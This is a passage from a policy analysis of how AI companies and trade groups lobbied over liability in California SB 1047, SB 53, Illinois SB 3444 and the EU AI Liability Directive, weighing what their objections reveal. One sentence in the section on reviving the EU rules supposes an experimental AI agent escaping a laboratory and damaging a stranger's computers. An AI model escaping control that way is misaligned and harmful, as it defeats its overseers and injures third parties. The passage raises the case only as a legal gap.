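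Anthropic's second letter went to Governor Newsom on August 21, the same day as OpenAI's. Anthropic (2024) judged the bill to be about halfway between the old version and the one it had proposed, and thought its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it wasn't certain. It named the clearer standard of care as one of the main benefits. It still worried about audits, injunctions before harm, customer checks by cloud companies, short deadlines for reporting incidents, and whistleblower rules it considered too broad.

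### The associations' letters

Chamber of Progress (2024) wrote in March about a much earlier draft of the bill. It complained that "third-party, after-the-fact liability" would force developers to imagine every possible misuse before training a model. It also thought the bill favored established companies, because the bill treated models built on existing ones more leniently than new ones. It liked one part, a public computing cluster for researchers.

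The bill already had a reasonable care standard when Chamber of Progress, NetChoice and R Street jointly requested a veto. The groups still objected that it regulated the making of models instead of their misuse, and they called the harms theoretical. As an example of uncertainty, they cited the bill's cost threshold, which depended on the "average market price" of cloud computing. That average would be hard to work out because large buyers negotiate private discounts.

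The strongest language about liability came from the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and 13 other associations on September 6. Their first complaint was "untenable liability risks". They compared a developer to an engine maker who must guarantee that nobody will ever put the engine in a dangerous car, and who is "automatically liable" if somebody does. They then objected to customer checks, shutdown requirements and vague terms.

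Two other trade associations questioned whether liability could work at all. SIIA and CTA (2024) objected that the bill assumed developers could assure the safety of their models "if faced with the specter of legal liability", when no standards existed for measuring the risks. This challenges the second step of the argument from lobbying, because more care will not reduce M if nobody knows which precautions work. But liability also gives companies a reason to find out which precautions work. Anthropic made this point in August, when it listed pushing companies to invest in the science of risk reduction as one of the bill's benefits.

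### Sorting the objections by cost

The table assigns each main objection to one of the five parts of the cost. Some assignments are debatable. For example, vague terms could raise payouts as well as legal bills.

| Objection | Part of the cost | Who raised it | In the final bill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for what others do with a model | M, payouts | Meta, NetChoice, Chamber of Progress, California Chamber of Commerce | Yes, with a reasonable care standard |
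| Penalties and court orders before harm | M and K | Andreessen Horowitz, Anthropic | Partly |
| Perjury | K, compliance | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator, Anthropic | No |
| Testing, audits, shutdown and customer checks | K | Andreessen Horowitz, California Chamber of Commerce, and Anthropic on some | Mostly |
| New state agency | K | Anthropic | Partly |
| Vague terms and thresholds | K | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator, NetChoice, California Chamber of Commerce | Partly |
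| Help for large or established companies | B, advantage to rivals | Andreessen Horowitz, Chamber of Progress | Partly |
| Federal action is better | None of the five directly | OpenAI, California Chamber of Commerce | Yes |

Nothing in the table falls under N, the cost of weak suits, or R, damage to reputation. N is absent because the bill gave injured people no new right to sue, so it could have produced nuisance suits only indirectly. The nearest thing to R is a complaint by Andreessen Horowitz that rivals could get confidential safety reports through public records requests, and the final bill exempted the protocols and audit reports from such requests. But a company worried about embarrassing trials would be unlikely to say so in a letter to a legislator, so the absence of R is weak evidence that companies weren't worried about their reputations.

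Compliance costs take up most of the table, but counting complaints may understate how much the companies minded liability. A single large M can matter more to a company than six small items under K. Letter writers also choose the arguments they expect to persuade, and objecting to having to compensate victims isn't persuasive. That may be why the strongest complaints about liability came from associations, while OpenAI left the subject out.

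### Why fight a bill that added so little?

In his July letter, Wiener pointed out that anyone harmed by an AI model could already sue its developer under ordinary tort law, whatever the model's size and in nearly every state. SB 1047 let only one official sue, and only over the largest models. He called the liability it created "profoundly smaller and more narrow" than what already existed. Ramakrishnan's view that the bill mostly clarified existing law supports Wiener's point. If that is correct, companies already faced most of the liability they might have feared, so fear of liability gave them little reason to oppose the bill.

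Andreessen Horowitz replied that existing liability is smaller than Wiener suggested. Developers and users usually have a contract, and California courts generally don't allow negligence claims for purely financial losses that a contract covers. This is a reasonable point about business customers, but it applies much less to the disasters in SB 1047, because the victims of a bioweapon or an attack on a power grid would have no contract with the developer and would lose more than money.

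Existing law leaves it uncertain whether a developer is responsible when a stranger misuses its model. SB 1047 would have done much to settle that. Anthropic thought the bill ensured that developers "may share responsibility for foreseeable downstream risks", and approved. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, had the same effect in mind when it told the Assembly committee in June that liability should rest with the user who meant to do harm. Since a supporter and an opponent both expected this effect, the bill would probably have had it.

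The bill could also have made private lawsuits easier, even though it created no new right to sue. It left other laws in force and required developers to publish their protocols, with some redactions. A victim suing for negligence could then have compared the developer's promises with its conduct or with its rivals' promises. That evidence would have raised M under existing law.

SB 1047 would have let California's Attorney General act before harm occurred, which tort law mostly does not allow, and opponents were right to notice this. Wiener wrote that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed, but that was not true of the bill at the time. Two weeks earlier, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had listed the bill's remedies, which included injunctions against imminent threats and civil penalties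 that the committee did not tie to harm. Wiener's description wasn't quite true of the final version either, which allowed penalties for smaller harms and imminent threats. But the August amendments removed much of the power to act before harm, so if this had been the main objection, most of the opposition should have gone away then.

An Attorney General has staff, can demand documents such as the unredacted protocol, and doesn't need to find a victim willing to sue. The bill's penalties added little to the cost of a true disaster. A developer whose carelessness enables $500 million of damage may already owe $500 million under ordinary tort law, and the first penalty on a $100 million model would have raised that by up to 2%. An injunction is a greater threat, because a company that earns most of its revenue from one model could lose far more from an order to withdraw it than from any fine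 in the bill. Startups that depend on the model could also lose more than the amount of any fine. The risk of such an order explains the investors' interest in the shutdown power better than the penalties do.

Some objections were wrong because opponents misread the bill. Andreessen Horowitz stated that at least three existing models exceeded one of the bill's thresholds. That threshold, 3 × 10^25 operations, applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered, and no covered model existed. The firm also claimed that the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model in any way, but the bill's duties fell on companies that did a large amount of training themselves.

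On other points, Andreessen Horowitz read the bill more accurately than Wiener, its author. Wiener had assured the firm that the shutdown rule covered only models in the developer's control. The firm pointed out that the text applied this limit to modified copies but not to the original model, and the final version applied it to both.

The California Chamber of Commerce's letter called developers "automatically liable", but it also asked whether releasing a model could ever count as "reasonable care" if a catastrophe remained possible. The Chamber evidently knew that the bill's central duty was to take reasonable care, so "automatically liable" was rhetoric. Its question was fair, because courts have little experience in deciding how much precaution is enough against a small chance of mass death.

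The clearer duty is the best of the four explanations for the parts of the campaign that were about liability, and it fits open models best. A company that runs its model on its own computers can watch for misuse and cut off a customer, but it can do neither once it has published the model. The Assembly committee admitted this difficulty in June. Under the bill, the original developer stayed responsible for a model until someone had fine-tuned it with nearly a third of the computing power of the main threshold, and the committee was not sure that anyone could guarantee a model's safety through that much fine-tuning. GPT-4 was trained on about 13 trillion tokens (pieces of text), according to leaked figures, while OpenAI reported that fine-tuning began to change a model's behavior after about 200,000 tokens, or one 65-millionth as many.

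SB 1047's final wording on fine-tuned copies of a model was muddled. Read literally, it made the original developer responsible for a copy only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, which would exclude the cheap retraining that worried people. This was probably a drafting mistake, but it gives some support to the complaints that the bill was vague.

For a developer of open models, then, taking more care may reduce M very little, and the reliable way to reduce it is to stop publishing the most capable models. Meta predicted that this would happen. It could have given that warning whether or not it believed it, but the warning is still a prediction that liability would deter, by making companies do less of the risky activity. Whether that would be good depends on how dangerous open models are, which was what the two sides actually disagreed about.

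### Whether opposition fell when the terms softened

Softening the bill did not win over most of its opponents. In June the California Chamber of Commerce had complained about potential criminal liability, a shutdown rule that covered models the developer no longer controlled, and a catch-22 in which developers had to certify a model as safe before they could train it. By September lawmakers had dealt with all three complaints. The Chamber and its allies then dismissed the amendments as changes "at the edges" and told Newsom that there was "no fixing this bill". OpenAI sent its letter of opposition only after lawmakers had softened the bill. The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched, asked for a veto, citing open innovation.

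Continued opposition after the amendments has two possible explanations. The amendments kept responsibility for downstream misuse, so a company that objected mainly to that had no reason to change its mind. A group that would have fought any version of the bill would also have remained opposed. The list of registered opponents in the June analysis suggests that there were plenty of such groups. None of the 19 opponents listed is a developer of frontier models, and they include the California Land Title Association, the California Fuels and Convenience Alliance and the Flasher Barricade Association. These three groups can't have been objecting to the cost of compensating victims of their own AI models.

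Some of the persistent critics had no money at stake. On August 19, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) thanked Wiener for making the bill clearer and more flexible but still opposed it because of its "underlying construct". They may have been echoing companies in their districts. But people who will never be defendants can have reasons to dislike a bill like this, and a developer could have shared those reasons.

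Even a large fall in opposition would have been hard to interpret, because the August amendments changed the provisions on perjury, the new agency, penalties and the standard of care all at once.

### Anthropic's shift and xAI's support

Anthropic is the only major developer that explained in detail what it wanted changed and then shifted its position after lawmakers made some of those changes. Lawmakers removed the agency, the perjury clause and the pricing rules, and made the quality of a company's protocol relevant to whether it had taken reasonable care. They kept the customer checks and the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which Anthropic had wanted to extend to 15 days. The company had objected to enforcement before any harm occurred and asked for liability after harm instead. Someone who accepted the argument from lobbying would expect nearly the opposite from a developer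 that might have to pay.

One explanation is that Anthropic thought liability would work and wanted it to. Anthropic wrote that tying liability to the quality of protocols should encourage companies to write ones that prevent catastrophes. If Anthropic was sincere, it supported the rule because it expected the rule to change companies' conduct, including its own. The earlier calculation lowered the probability that liability binds when a company did not oppose a rule. That assumed companies dislike whatever binds them, which may not be true of Anthropic.

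Explanation B is less flattering. Anthropic already had a detailed protocol and had found it a reasonable burden. A court applying SB 1047 would have compared each developer's protocol with its rivals', and the company with the most elaborate one would have had the least to fear. Anthropic said it wanted to "systematize and incentivize this attitude across the industry". That aim may have been public-spirited, but achieving it would also have raised competitors' costs.

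It is also possible that Anthropic accepted liability for catastrophes because it could never have paid for one. The evidence is mildly against this, since Anthropic suggested regulating insurance as another way to give developers the right incentives. The evidence is only mild because Anthropic didn't commit itself to compulsory cover, and making the suggestion required nothing of it.

In July the company had also recommended its approach to skeptics on the ground that they could choose not to guard against risks they didn't believe in, "at their own peril". If skeptics did make that choice, liability alone would have the least effect on the developers that take catastrophes least seriously, which may be the ones whose conduct most needs to change.

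xAI's support is harder to read because there is no similar list of demands. Elon Musk, who runs the company, had signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, so backing the bill was consistent with his earlier views. It was also consistent with wanting to slow down competitors that were ahead. In either case, a developer that the bill was likely to cover did not think M and K were large enough to outweigh the rest. The bill's liability terms were evidently not intolerable to every company that might have had to live with them.

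### The veto

The Assembly passed the final bill by 48 votes to 16, and Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. According to Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*, his main objection was that the bill sorted models by size and cost instead of by how people used them. The bill would have exempted small models making decisions in dangerous settings while imposing strict rules on large models doing harmless work. *SB 1047* does not list liability among his reasons for the veto.

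The governor's objection closely matched one that industry had been making. In a letter three weeks earlier, the California Chamber of Commerce had told him that a threshold based on computing power was both too broad and too narrow, and had quoted his own warning about chasing "a shiny object". The similarity doesn't establish that the letter persuaded him, or that he was indifferent to liability. If he did worry about lawsuits against California's most valuable industry, he could well have preferred to talk about thresholds.

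After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom convened a group of experts to propose a different framework for frontier models (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). Wiener's new bill the following year, SB 53, contained no liability for harm, although in his veto Newsom had not asked him to remove it.

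## Separating lobbying from other causes in the EU directive's withdrawal

The European Union's AI Liability Directive also failed after industry groups asked officials to drop it. Governments, legislators and companies all objected in writing, so a reader can check how much the companies contributed to the outcome. Only the European Commission can propose such a law, and the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, must then both agree to it. Neither had adopted a position when the Commission withdrew the proposal.

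### What the directive would have changed

The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) would still have required an injured person to prove fault under national law, but it would have made fault easier to prove.

Under Article 3, a court could order the developer or business user of a high-risk AI system to hand over relevant records. (The EU's AI Act classes systems used in areas such as hiring as high-risk.) The injured person could ask for the records before suing if she showed that her claim was plausible. The court had to limit the order to what the claim needed and protect trade secrets. If a defendant disobeyed, the court would presume that the defendant had broken its duty of care unless the defendant proved otherwise.

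Article 4 of the directive dealt with causation. A claimant has to show that the company's fault influenced the AI system's output and that the output caused her loss. Article 4 helped only with the first of these. If she proved the rest, and the fault was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, the court would presume that it had, though the defendant could rebut this. For systems outside the high-risk category, the presumption applied only if the court thought the influence excessively difficult for her to prove.

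The Commission refused to reverse the burden of proof because doing so would expose companies to higher liability risks and might hold back innovation. It left strict liability for a later review, along with compulsory insurance, the usual remedy for judgment-proof companies. In its public consultation, which drew 233 responses, most businesses thought strict liability disproportionate. Easing the burden of proof had more support, particularly among smaller firms. The industry groups that attacked the directive in 2025 were therefore opposing a text that the Commission had already softened to meet business objections.

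### One claim under both sets of rules

Suppose an employer uses an AI system that rejects job applicants automatically. The developer was careless about its training data, and the system turns down a qualified nurse, who loses €30,000 in wages. The law in the nurse's country compensates this kind of loss. Each side would spend €10,000 on a lawsuit, and the loser pays both sides' legal costs, as is usual in most member states. The probabilities below are invented.

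| | Existing law | With the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of proving that the developer was careless | 50% | 75% |
| Chance of then connecting the carelessness to the rejection | 40% | 80% |
| Chance of winning | 20% | 60% |
| Average result of suing, for the nurse | €10,000 loss | €10,000 gain |
| Expected cost to the developer | Nothing, because she doesn't sue | €30,000 |

If the system wrongly rejects 100 such applicants a year, the developer's expected cost rises from nothing to €3 million. A developer that could fix its data for €1 million would now do so. In this example the directive deters, even though it leaves the standard of care unchanged.

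Nearly all of the increase is M, the expected payments on well-founded claims, and it falls on developers that were at fault. Someone with a groundless claim against a careful developer might have a 10% chance of winning through a court's mistake. She would lose €15,000 on average by suing, so she wouldn't. But she might still ask for the records, which would cost her less, and the developer would have to pay lawyers to respond, which is part of N, the cost of weak claims. The proposal left unclear who would pay for such requests, and the Czech government asked about this. The records could also embarrass the developer (R). K, the cost of compliance, would hardly change, because the AI Act already required companies to keep the records.

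The phishing victims would have gained much less. An agent that runs online businesses probably isn't high-risk under the AI Act, so the victims couldn't have used Article 3 and would still have had to prove carelessness. In the Council of the European Union's *Comments from Member States* (2024), which collects written views from 14 governments, France noted that the text also left out providers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Frontier developers had less to fear from the 2022 text than companies selling hiring software did.

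They may have worried about how the text might change. In September 2024, a study by Parliament's research service proposed extending the directive to general-purpose AI and to software. A month later Hungary, which was chairing the Council's meetings, circulated the *Presidency Discussion Paper on the AI Liability Directive Proposal* (2024). Governments had complained that Article 4 was too complicated, and Hungary simplified it by removing most of the conditions on the presumption, including the special treatment of high-risk systems. This would also have made the directive considerably more useful to claimants.

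Denmark objected to a wider directive, warning that if the presumption covered every AI application, even suppliers of lower-risk systems would come under pressure to pay for the safeguards that the AI Act requires only of high-risk ones. This criticism amounts to a prediction that liability would make companies take more care. It is more useful evidence on deterrence than a trade association's complaint because the Danish government would not have been paying most of the damages.

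### From announcement to withdrawal

Legislators had set the proposal aside while finishing the AI Act and returned to it in July 2024. On February 11, 2025, the Commission adopted a work programme that listed the directive for withdrawal. IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, reported that the programme's annex gave the reason as "No foreseeable agreement". Parliament and the Council had six months to object.

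Axel Voss, the German centre-right member of the European Parliament (MEP) in charge of the directive, tried to save it. Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect* describes a letter in which he and Benifei, an Italian Socialist, asked the Commission to update the directive and include it in its next digital package. In April, the *Open Letter to the European Commission* (2025) from civil society groups conceded that the proposal could be improved and asked for immediate work on new rules. But in May, Parliament's internal market committee voted 32 to 15 to reject the text.

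The Commission confirmed its decision in July and formally withdrew the proposal on October 6. In December, Parliament's legal affairs committee decided not to challenge the withdrawal in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

"No foreseeable agreement" was a forecast, since the negotiations had barely started. Voss had planned a draft report for June 2025 and a vote of the full Parliament in February 2026. Kroet's *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals* notes that the Commission gave the same reason for dropping a proposal on patents, which Parliament had approved a year earlier. So the phrase alone doesn't establish that disagreement was the real reason.

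### Disagreement among governments

The Council's papers are better evidence of disagreement. France recalled that at a meeting on May 17, 2024, a majority of member states had expressed serious reservations about continuing. It thought French law could handle AI cases and did not want talks to resume. Finland strongly opposed disclosure before a lawsuit. Sweden wanted the presumptions deleted. Italy feared that Article 3 would bring more unfounded claims, a concern companies often raise too.

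Other governments disliked the text because it offered victims too little. The Netherlands thought its conditions would make it harder for Dutch claimants to prove their cases. Belgium and Austria thought it was too complicated for how little it helped. Belgium added that the text did not cover harm a person caused by following an AI system's advice, so a company could escape the directive by having an employee rubber-stamp that advice. The nurse in the example would have lost her new rights if a recruiter had clicked "reject" on the system's advice.

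By November the opposition had hardened. Bertuzzi (2024), in *EU countries voice opposition to draft European AI Liability Directive*, reported that many governments saw no added value in the directive and that France, Italy and Denmark were especially vocal in trying to stop it. A group of at least four governments can block a law like this in the Council if they represent more than 35% of the EU's population. France, Italy, Denmark, Sweden, Finland and the Netherlands together have about 37%. The Dutch might well have accepted a simpler text, so a blocking group was possible but not certain.

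Poland is harder to place because Polish names appear on both sides. Kosma Złotowski, a Polish conservative, drafted the internal market committee's call to reject the directive, and a Polish employers' union signed an industry statement against it. But neither spoke for the Polish government, which chaired the Council's meetings in the first half of 2025. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, an official history of the file, records that the Polish presidency wanted to continue work on it, and Agence Europe's *Timetable for AI liability directive coming into focus* lists this among the presidency's priorities. In its written comments, Poland worried that Article 4 might leave people harmed by lower-risk systems without adequate protection, but it did not ask for the proposal to be rejected. The Polish government therefore belongs with the critics who wanted a better text. However,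 there is little sign that it defended the proposal after February. Euronews' *European Parliament to grill Commission over ditched AI liability rules* found no plans among member states to discuss the withdrawal at working level.

### What the companies did

Industry groups first asked for changes to the directive. In *European Commission's proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive (AILD)* (2023), Eurochambres sought stronger protection for trade secrets and clearer conditions for the presumption. On January 29, 2025, 12 associations issued *Industry Coalition Calls for Withdrawal of AI Liability Directive* (2025), arguing that the directive would add complexity and cost, discourage investment and disturb the way businesses divide liability by contract. The signatories included CCIA Europe, which represents large technology companies, and groups representing medical device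 and drug makers. The Commission announced the withdrawal 13 days later.

The timing makes influence plausible, but the governments' reservations were at least eight months old by then. No AI developer signed the statement in its own name, so as evidence it has the usual weakness of association letters.

Parliament's debates contain some evidence of lobbying. Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* quotes a Liberal MEP who called the directive "profoundly unnecessary". She had met many "stakeholders", and many of them had told her that the proposal should be dropped because existing law covered every known case. The companies' argument had at least reached a legislator who agreed with it, though she may have agreed before the meetings.

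The available meeting records show less. Olivier Hoedeman of the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory asked for documents on 17 meetings, held from January to April 2025, between technology companies or their associations and the staff of Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible for the directive. None of the listed subjects mentions AI liability, although IBM's meeting on January 29 was listed as covering "Artificial Intelligence" and could have included it. Only that meeting and one with Meta on the same day took place before the day of the withdrawal announcement.

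McGrath's office may also have been the wrong place to look for lobbying. *AI developers, users see EU's AI liability law dropped* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, pushed hard for the withdrawal, while McGrath was "not fully invested" in defending the file. Records of Virkkunen's meetings would be more informative. Records from the French, Italian and Danish governments would be too, because companies may have lobbied them before they raised reservations that looked independent.

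Voss told IAPP that the directive was probably withdrawn because of pressure from lobbyists who saw liability rules as "an existential threat to their business models". He knew the directive as well as anyone, but he was defending his own project, and he was inferring motives without citing a document or a meeting.

### Simplification and American pressure

Virkkunen said that dropping the directive would cut red tape and make Europe more competitive. The Commission had made simplification a priority, and the 12 associations cited that priority to it. It is therefore hard to tell whether the associations persuaded the Commission or merely gave it arguments for something it already wanted to do. According to LexisNexis' *EU to withdraw AI Liability Directive unless Parliament and Council commit* (2025), the directive was added to the list of withdrawals at the last minute, after Virkkunen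 intervened.

She also said that member states would have applied the directive differently. That is true of many directives, but without this one, companies and victims face 27 separate national systems. Voss argued that large technology firms could cope with those differences better than European startups could. If he was right, the withdrawal gave the largest companies an advantage (B) as well as a lower M.

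The announcement coincided with the AI summit in Paris, where US Vice President JD Vance criticized European technology rules. Tiemo Wölken, a German Socialist MEP, pointed out that the withdrawal followed a meeting there between Vance and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. He sued when the Commission did not answer his requests for documents. Virkkunen denied that Washington had influenced the decision (Gülen, 2025, *Europe dials back AI rules and officials deny U.S. influence*). American pressure might explain a last-minute decision in February 2025, but it can't easily explain the reservations of May 2024, when Joe Biden was still president.

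### Opposing a rule and defeating it

Disagreement among governments is the best-documented reason the directive was in trouble. The simplification drive best explains why the Commission withdrew it in February instead of letting it stall. The industry campaign probably made that decision easier, but none of these documents shows that the directive would have passed without the campaign.

Companies deserve credit only for how much they reduced the directive's chances of becoming law. Suppose that in autumn 2024, when the governments were already sceptical, it had a 30% chance. If the industry campaign alone then reduced that to zero, companies would deserve credit for 30 percentage points and other causes for the other 70. The companies' share would be smaller if Virkkunen and the White House contributed to that reduction, and larger if the companies had also caused the governments' scepticism.

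The argument from lobbying concerns only what companies expected to pay, so whether lobbying caused the directive's withdrawal matters less than it might seem. Winning depends on votes and allies, and a company can easily defeat a rule it barely minds. The 12 associations' statement was also a short letter against a proposal that many governments already disliked. It took almost no effort to write, so the signatories could have sent it even if they had little at stake.

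### The stricter directive that passed

On the day it proposed the AI directive, the Commission also proposed a new Product Liability Directive to replace the one from 1985. The new Product Liability Directive entered into force in December 2024, and member states have until December 9, 2026, to put it into national law. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, and products now include software and AI. A person injured by a defective AI system has to prove the defect, the harm and that the defect caused the harm, though legal presumptions can help.

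The 12 associations told the Commission that the product directive should be "implemented and tested in practice" before the EU added anything else. If the overlap was their real objection, they should have been fairly comfortable with that directive, but two of the largest business lobbies were not. Before the Commission proposed the revision, CCIA Europe called the existing liability framework "well-functioning" and warned that reviewing it could hamper AI. During the negotiations, BusinessEurope asked in *Product liability and AI liability directives* that the new law cover only software embedded in other products, apply strict liability only to high-risk AI, and compensate only material damage.

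CCIA Europe thus thought the old law was enough in the first campaign and the new law was enough in the second. Its conclusion stayed the same when the law changed, which suggests that overlap was not its main reason for opposing the AI directive.

The insurers' record fits the overlap explanation better. In an early paper, Insurance Europe asked for limits on the AI directive and warned that disclosure would encourage litigation, some of it abusive. It called for withdrawal only after the product directive had passed, and gave that law's coverage of AI as one reason. It might also have noticed that withdrawal had become politically possible. Still, France and Belgium raised the overlap too, and they had no damages to avoid.

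The product directive only partly overlaps with the withdrawn one. It compensates injury, damage to property and certain other losses, but not purely financial ones, so the nurse who lost wages and the phishing victims who lost money would have no claim under it. It also lets a claimant demand evidence only from a defendant she has already sued, whereas Article 3 of the withdrawn directive would have helped her find out whom to sue.

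The associations glossed over this in their statement. They said Parliament's research service had confirmed "the absence of evidence of a clear legal gap". By their own description, the service had found only that the Commission's impact assessment was unclear about how the two directives fitted together. The service's later study, published four months before the statement, had recommended broadening the AI directive.

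The two outcomes also show that industry opposition has limited power by itself. If companies could veto liability rules in Brussels, they should have blocked the stricter law first. Instead, the weaker law was withdrawn, and the stricter product directive passed without the limit to embedded software that BusinessEurope wanted. The product directive updated a system that every member state already used, and legislators finished it before the simplification drive began.

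### The attempt to revive the rules

By October 2026 a series of incidents with AI agents had reopened the question. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, an interview with Benifei and others, Jahangir (2026) asks who should be responsible when a system causes harm during testing, before it goes on sale. The product directive covers products that a manufacturer has put on the market. If an experimental agent escapes from a laboratory and damages a stranger's computers, the victim would probably have to rely on national negligence law and face the difficulties of proof that the AI directive was meant to reduce. The claim that existing law covered every known case looks weaker than it did in January 2025.

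Parliament debated the withdrawal in Strasbourg on October 22. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called it "a big mistake" and asked for the directive to be brought back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a new liability act that would go beyond the old proposal by covering testing and development. OpenAI's Sam Altman had floated a similar idea for AI cyberattacks.

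Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. Parts of the Act are not yet in force. It also provides for fines and supervision instead of compensation, so it would not pay the nurse or the owner of the damaged computers. The centre-right is divided on this, since Voss belongs to the same political group as Kokalari.

Supporters of a new law also disagree about how strict it should be. *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study for Parliament's legal affairs committee, recommends strict liability for high-risk systems, with a single operator responsible for each. Most businesses had rejected strict liability in the Commission's original consultation. According to *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026), Parliament can ask for a new proposal but cannot introduce one itself,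 and the Commission defended its decision to withdraw the old one.

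## Comparing companies' positions as liability terms change from bill to bill

Companies were reacting to SB 1047 and the European directive as whole packages of rules, so their views on liability are hard to isolate. American bills since 2025 allow a better comparison because the same few developers have faced a California law with no liability for catastrophes, an Illinois bill that would have removed existing liability, and several federal proposals that would add more. If a company mainly minds M, the expected payments on well-founded claims, it should object less when a bill leaves liability out and more when a bill includes it.

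### Two laws without liability for catastrophes

SB 53 requires AI companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, according to Fortune (2026). Unlike SB 1047, it does not make them liable for catastrophic harm.

The industry lobbied against SB 53 anyway, but more quietly and on different grounds. In 2024, Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator and Chamber of Progress had publicly warned that liability would stifle small companies. Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* reports that opponents now complained of needless paperwork, exposed trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws, mostly in Senator Wiener's office instead of in op-eds. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy advocacy nonprofit, concluded that some opponents were "just never going to be happy."

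OpenAI's main request, from its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, was also about compliance. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, a letter to Governor Newsom, Lehane (2025) asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it signed the EU's code of practice for AI models or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the code and was already working with the agency, so this would have left it with almost no extra compliance costs. Lehane mentioned liability once, on behalf of other companies, saying he didn't want "a liability regime" to push small developers out of California.

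Liability can't account for all of the opposition to SB 1047, since much of the same industry opposed a bill without it. The drop in public opposition is more informative. Suppose private lobbying costs $1 million and raises the chance of defeating a bill by 5 percentage points, while a public campaign costs another $3 million and adds another 5 points. Private lobbying is worth the money if the company has at least $20 million at stake, but the public campaign is worth it only if the company has at least $60 million at stake. A company that did both in 2024 and only lobbied privately in 2025 behaved as though its stake had fallen below $60 million.

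Removing liability may explain that drop, but other things had changed too. SB 53 exempted the startups that Y Combinator speaks for, and lawmakers removed its third-party audits about a week before Transformer's report. The bill also drew on a report that Newsom commissioned, so opponents had less hope of a second veto. Dean Ball put the bill's chance of becoming law by the end of September at about 75%. Some companies may also have gone quiet only because complaints about paperwork suit private meetings better than op-eds. Liability probably accounted for less of the 2024 campaign than the drop in volume suggests.

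Like SB 1047, SB 53 could help plaintiffs indirectly, because they could cite companies' published safety policies in court, as Transformer pointed out. A company that objects to publishing its policies may be partly worried about this.

New York's RAISE Act fits the same pattern. Its original version required third-party audits, but lawmakers dropped them because of industry opposition, according to a Transformer report reproduced in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026). Lawmakers later aligned the act with SB 53, and each law can be enforced only by its state's attorney general. Audits are part of K, the cost of compliance and delay. The industry evidently minded K enough to fight over it even though the bill created no new liability for catastrophes.

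### An Illinois shield for mass harm

Illinois's SB 3444 would have done the opposite of SB 1047 by removing existing liability. According to Munis (2026) in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, a frontier developer would not have been liable for an incident that killed or seriously injured 100 or more people, or that caused more than $1 billion in property damage, even if its AI model helped someone make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The exemption would have applied only if the developer had a public safety plan and had not caused the incident "intentionally or recklessly". The bill had no means of enforcing the plan.

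Recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it, which is much harder to prove than carelessness. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the bill set the bar "very low". Gabriel Weil called it "pretty indefensible" because developers would get near-total protection from liability for extreme events in return for a weak requirement.

SB 3444's threshold would have given developers the least financial reason to prevent the accidents that do the most harm. A developer whose carelessness caused $900 million of property damage could have owed the full amount, but if the same carelessness had caused $1.1 billion, the developer would have owed nothing.

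In the earlier catastrophe example, the company that could pay $40 billion did $60 million of safety work a year to avoid liability under negligence law. If skipping that work is careless but not reckless, a shield like this lets the company skip it and owe nothing. The company saves $60 million a year, and the risk to everyone else doubles. The company that could pay only $20 billion already wasn't doing the work, so the shield saves it $40 million a year in expected damages without changing its conduct.

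A developer's support for such a shield is better evidence than general opposition to a bill. A company can oppose a bill because of any of the five parts of its cost, but a shield limited to mass harm affects mainly M. People could still sue over smaller injuries, even with weak cases. The company would save no paperwork, since it has to publish a plan to qualify. A company that wants the shield presumably expects existing law to make it pay something for a catastrophe.

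The amount at stake is also clearer with SB 3444, which would have removed nearly all existing liability for catastrophes, whereas SB 1047 may have added little. A company's support for SB 3444 is therefore better evidence of how much that liability matters to it than its position on SB 1047.

### What OpenAI said in April and in May

OpenAI testified in favor of SB 3444. In April 2026 a spokesperson told Wired the company supported the bill's approach because it reduced the risk of serious harm while "still allowing this technology to get into the hands" of people and businesses. Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state government relations, said transparency laws should make developers accountable and "not provide a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability." Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, called SB 3444 a contender for the worst state AI bill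 ever.

In May, Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told the Illinois Senate in writing that "we do not support the liability safe harbor" in SB 3444. She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it would help bring state rules into line with emerging national standards. She added that the company had been "silent" on the safe harbor and that some people had mistaken this for an endorsement.

Her account fits the wording of the April statement, which did not mention liability. It also fits OpenAI's letter to Newsom the previous August, in which the company asked for state rules to match federal and European ones. So OpenAI probably did want harmonization.

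It is harder to believe that OpenAI had no view on the shield. Since the bill could not enforce the safety plan, the shield was its main legal effect, and a company that supports a bill's "approach" would normally know its main effect. OpenAI also had a chance to correct the record in April, when Fortune asked it about SB 3444 after Anthropic had attacked the shield. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI supported transparency and had worked with California and New York on safety frameworks and penalties for noncompliance. The company disowned the shield only in May, after a month of criticism.

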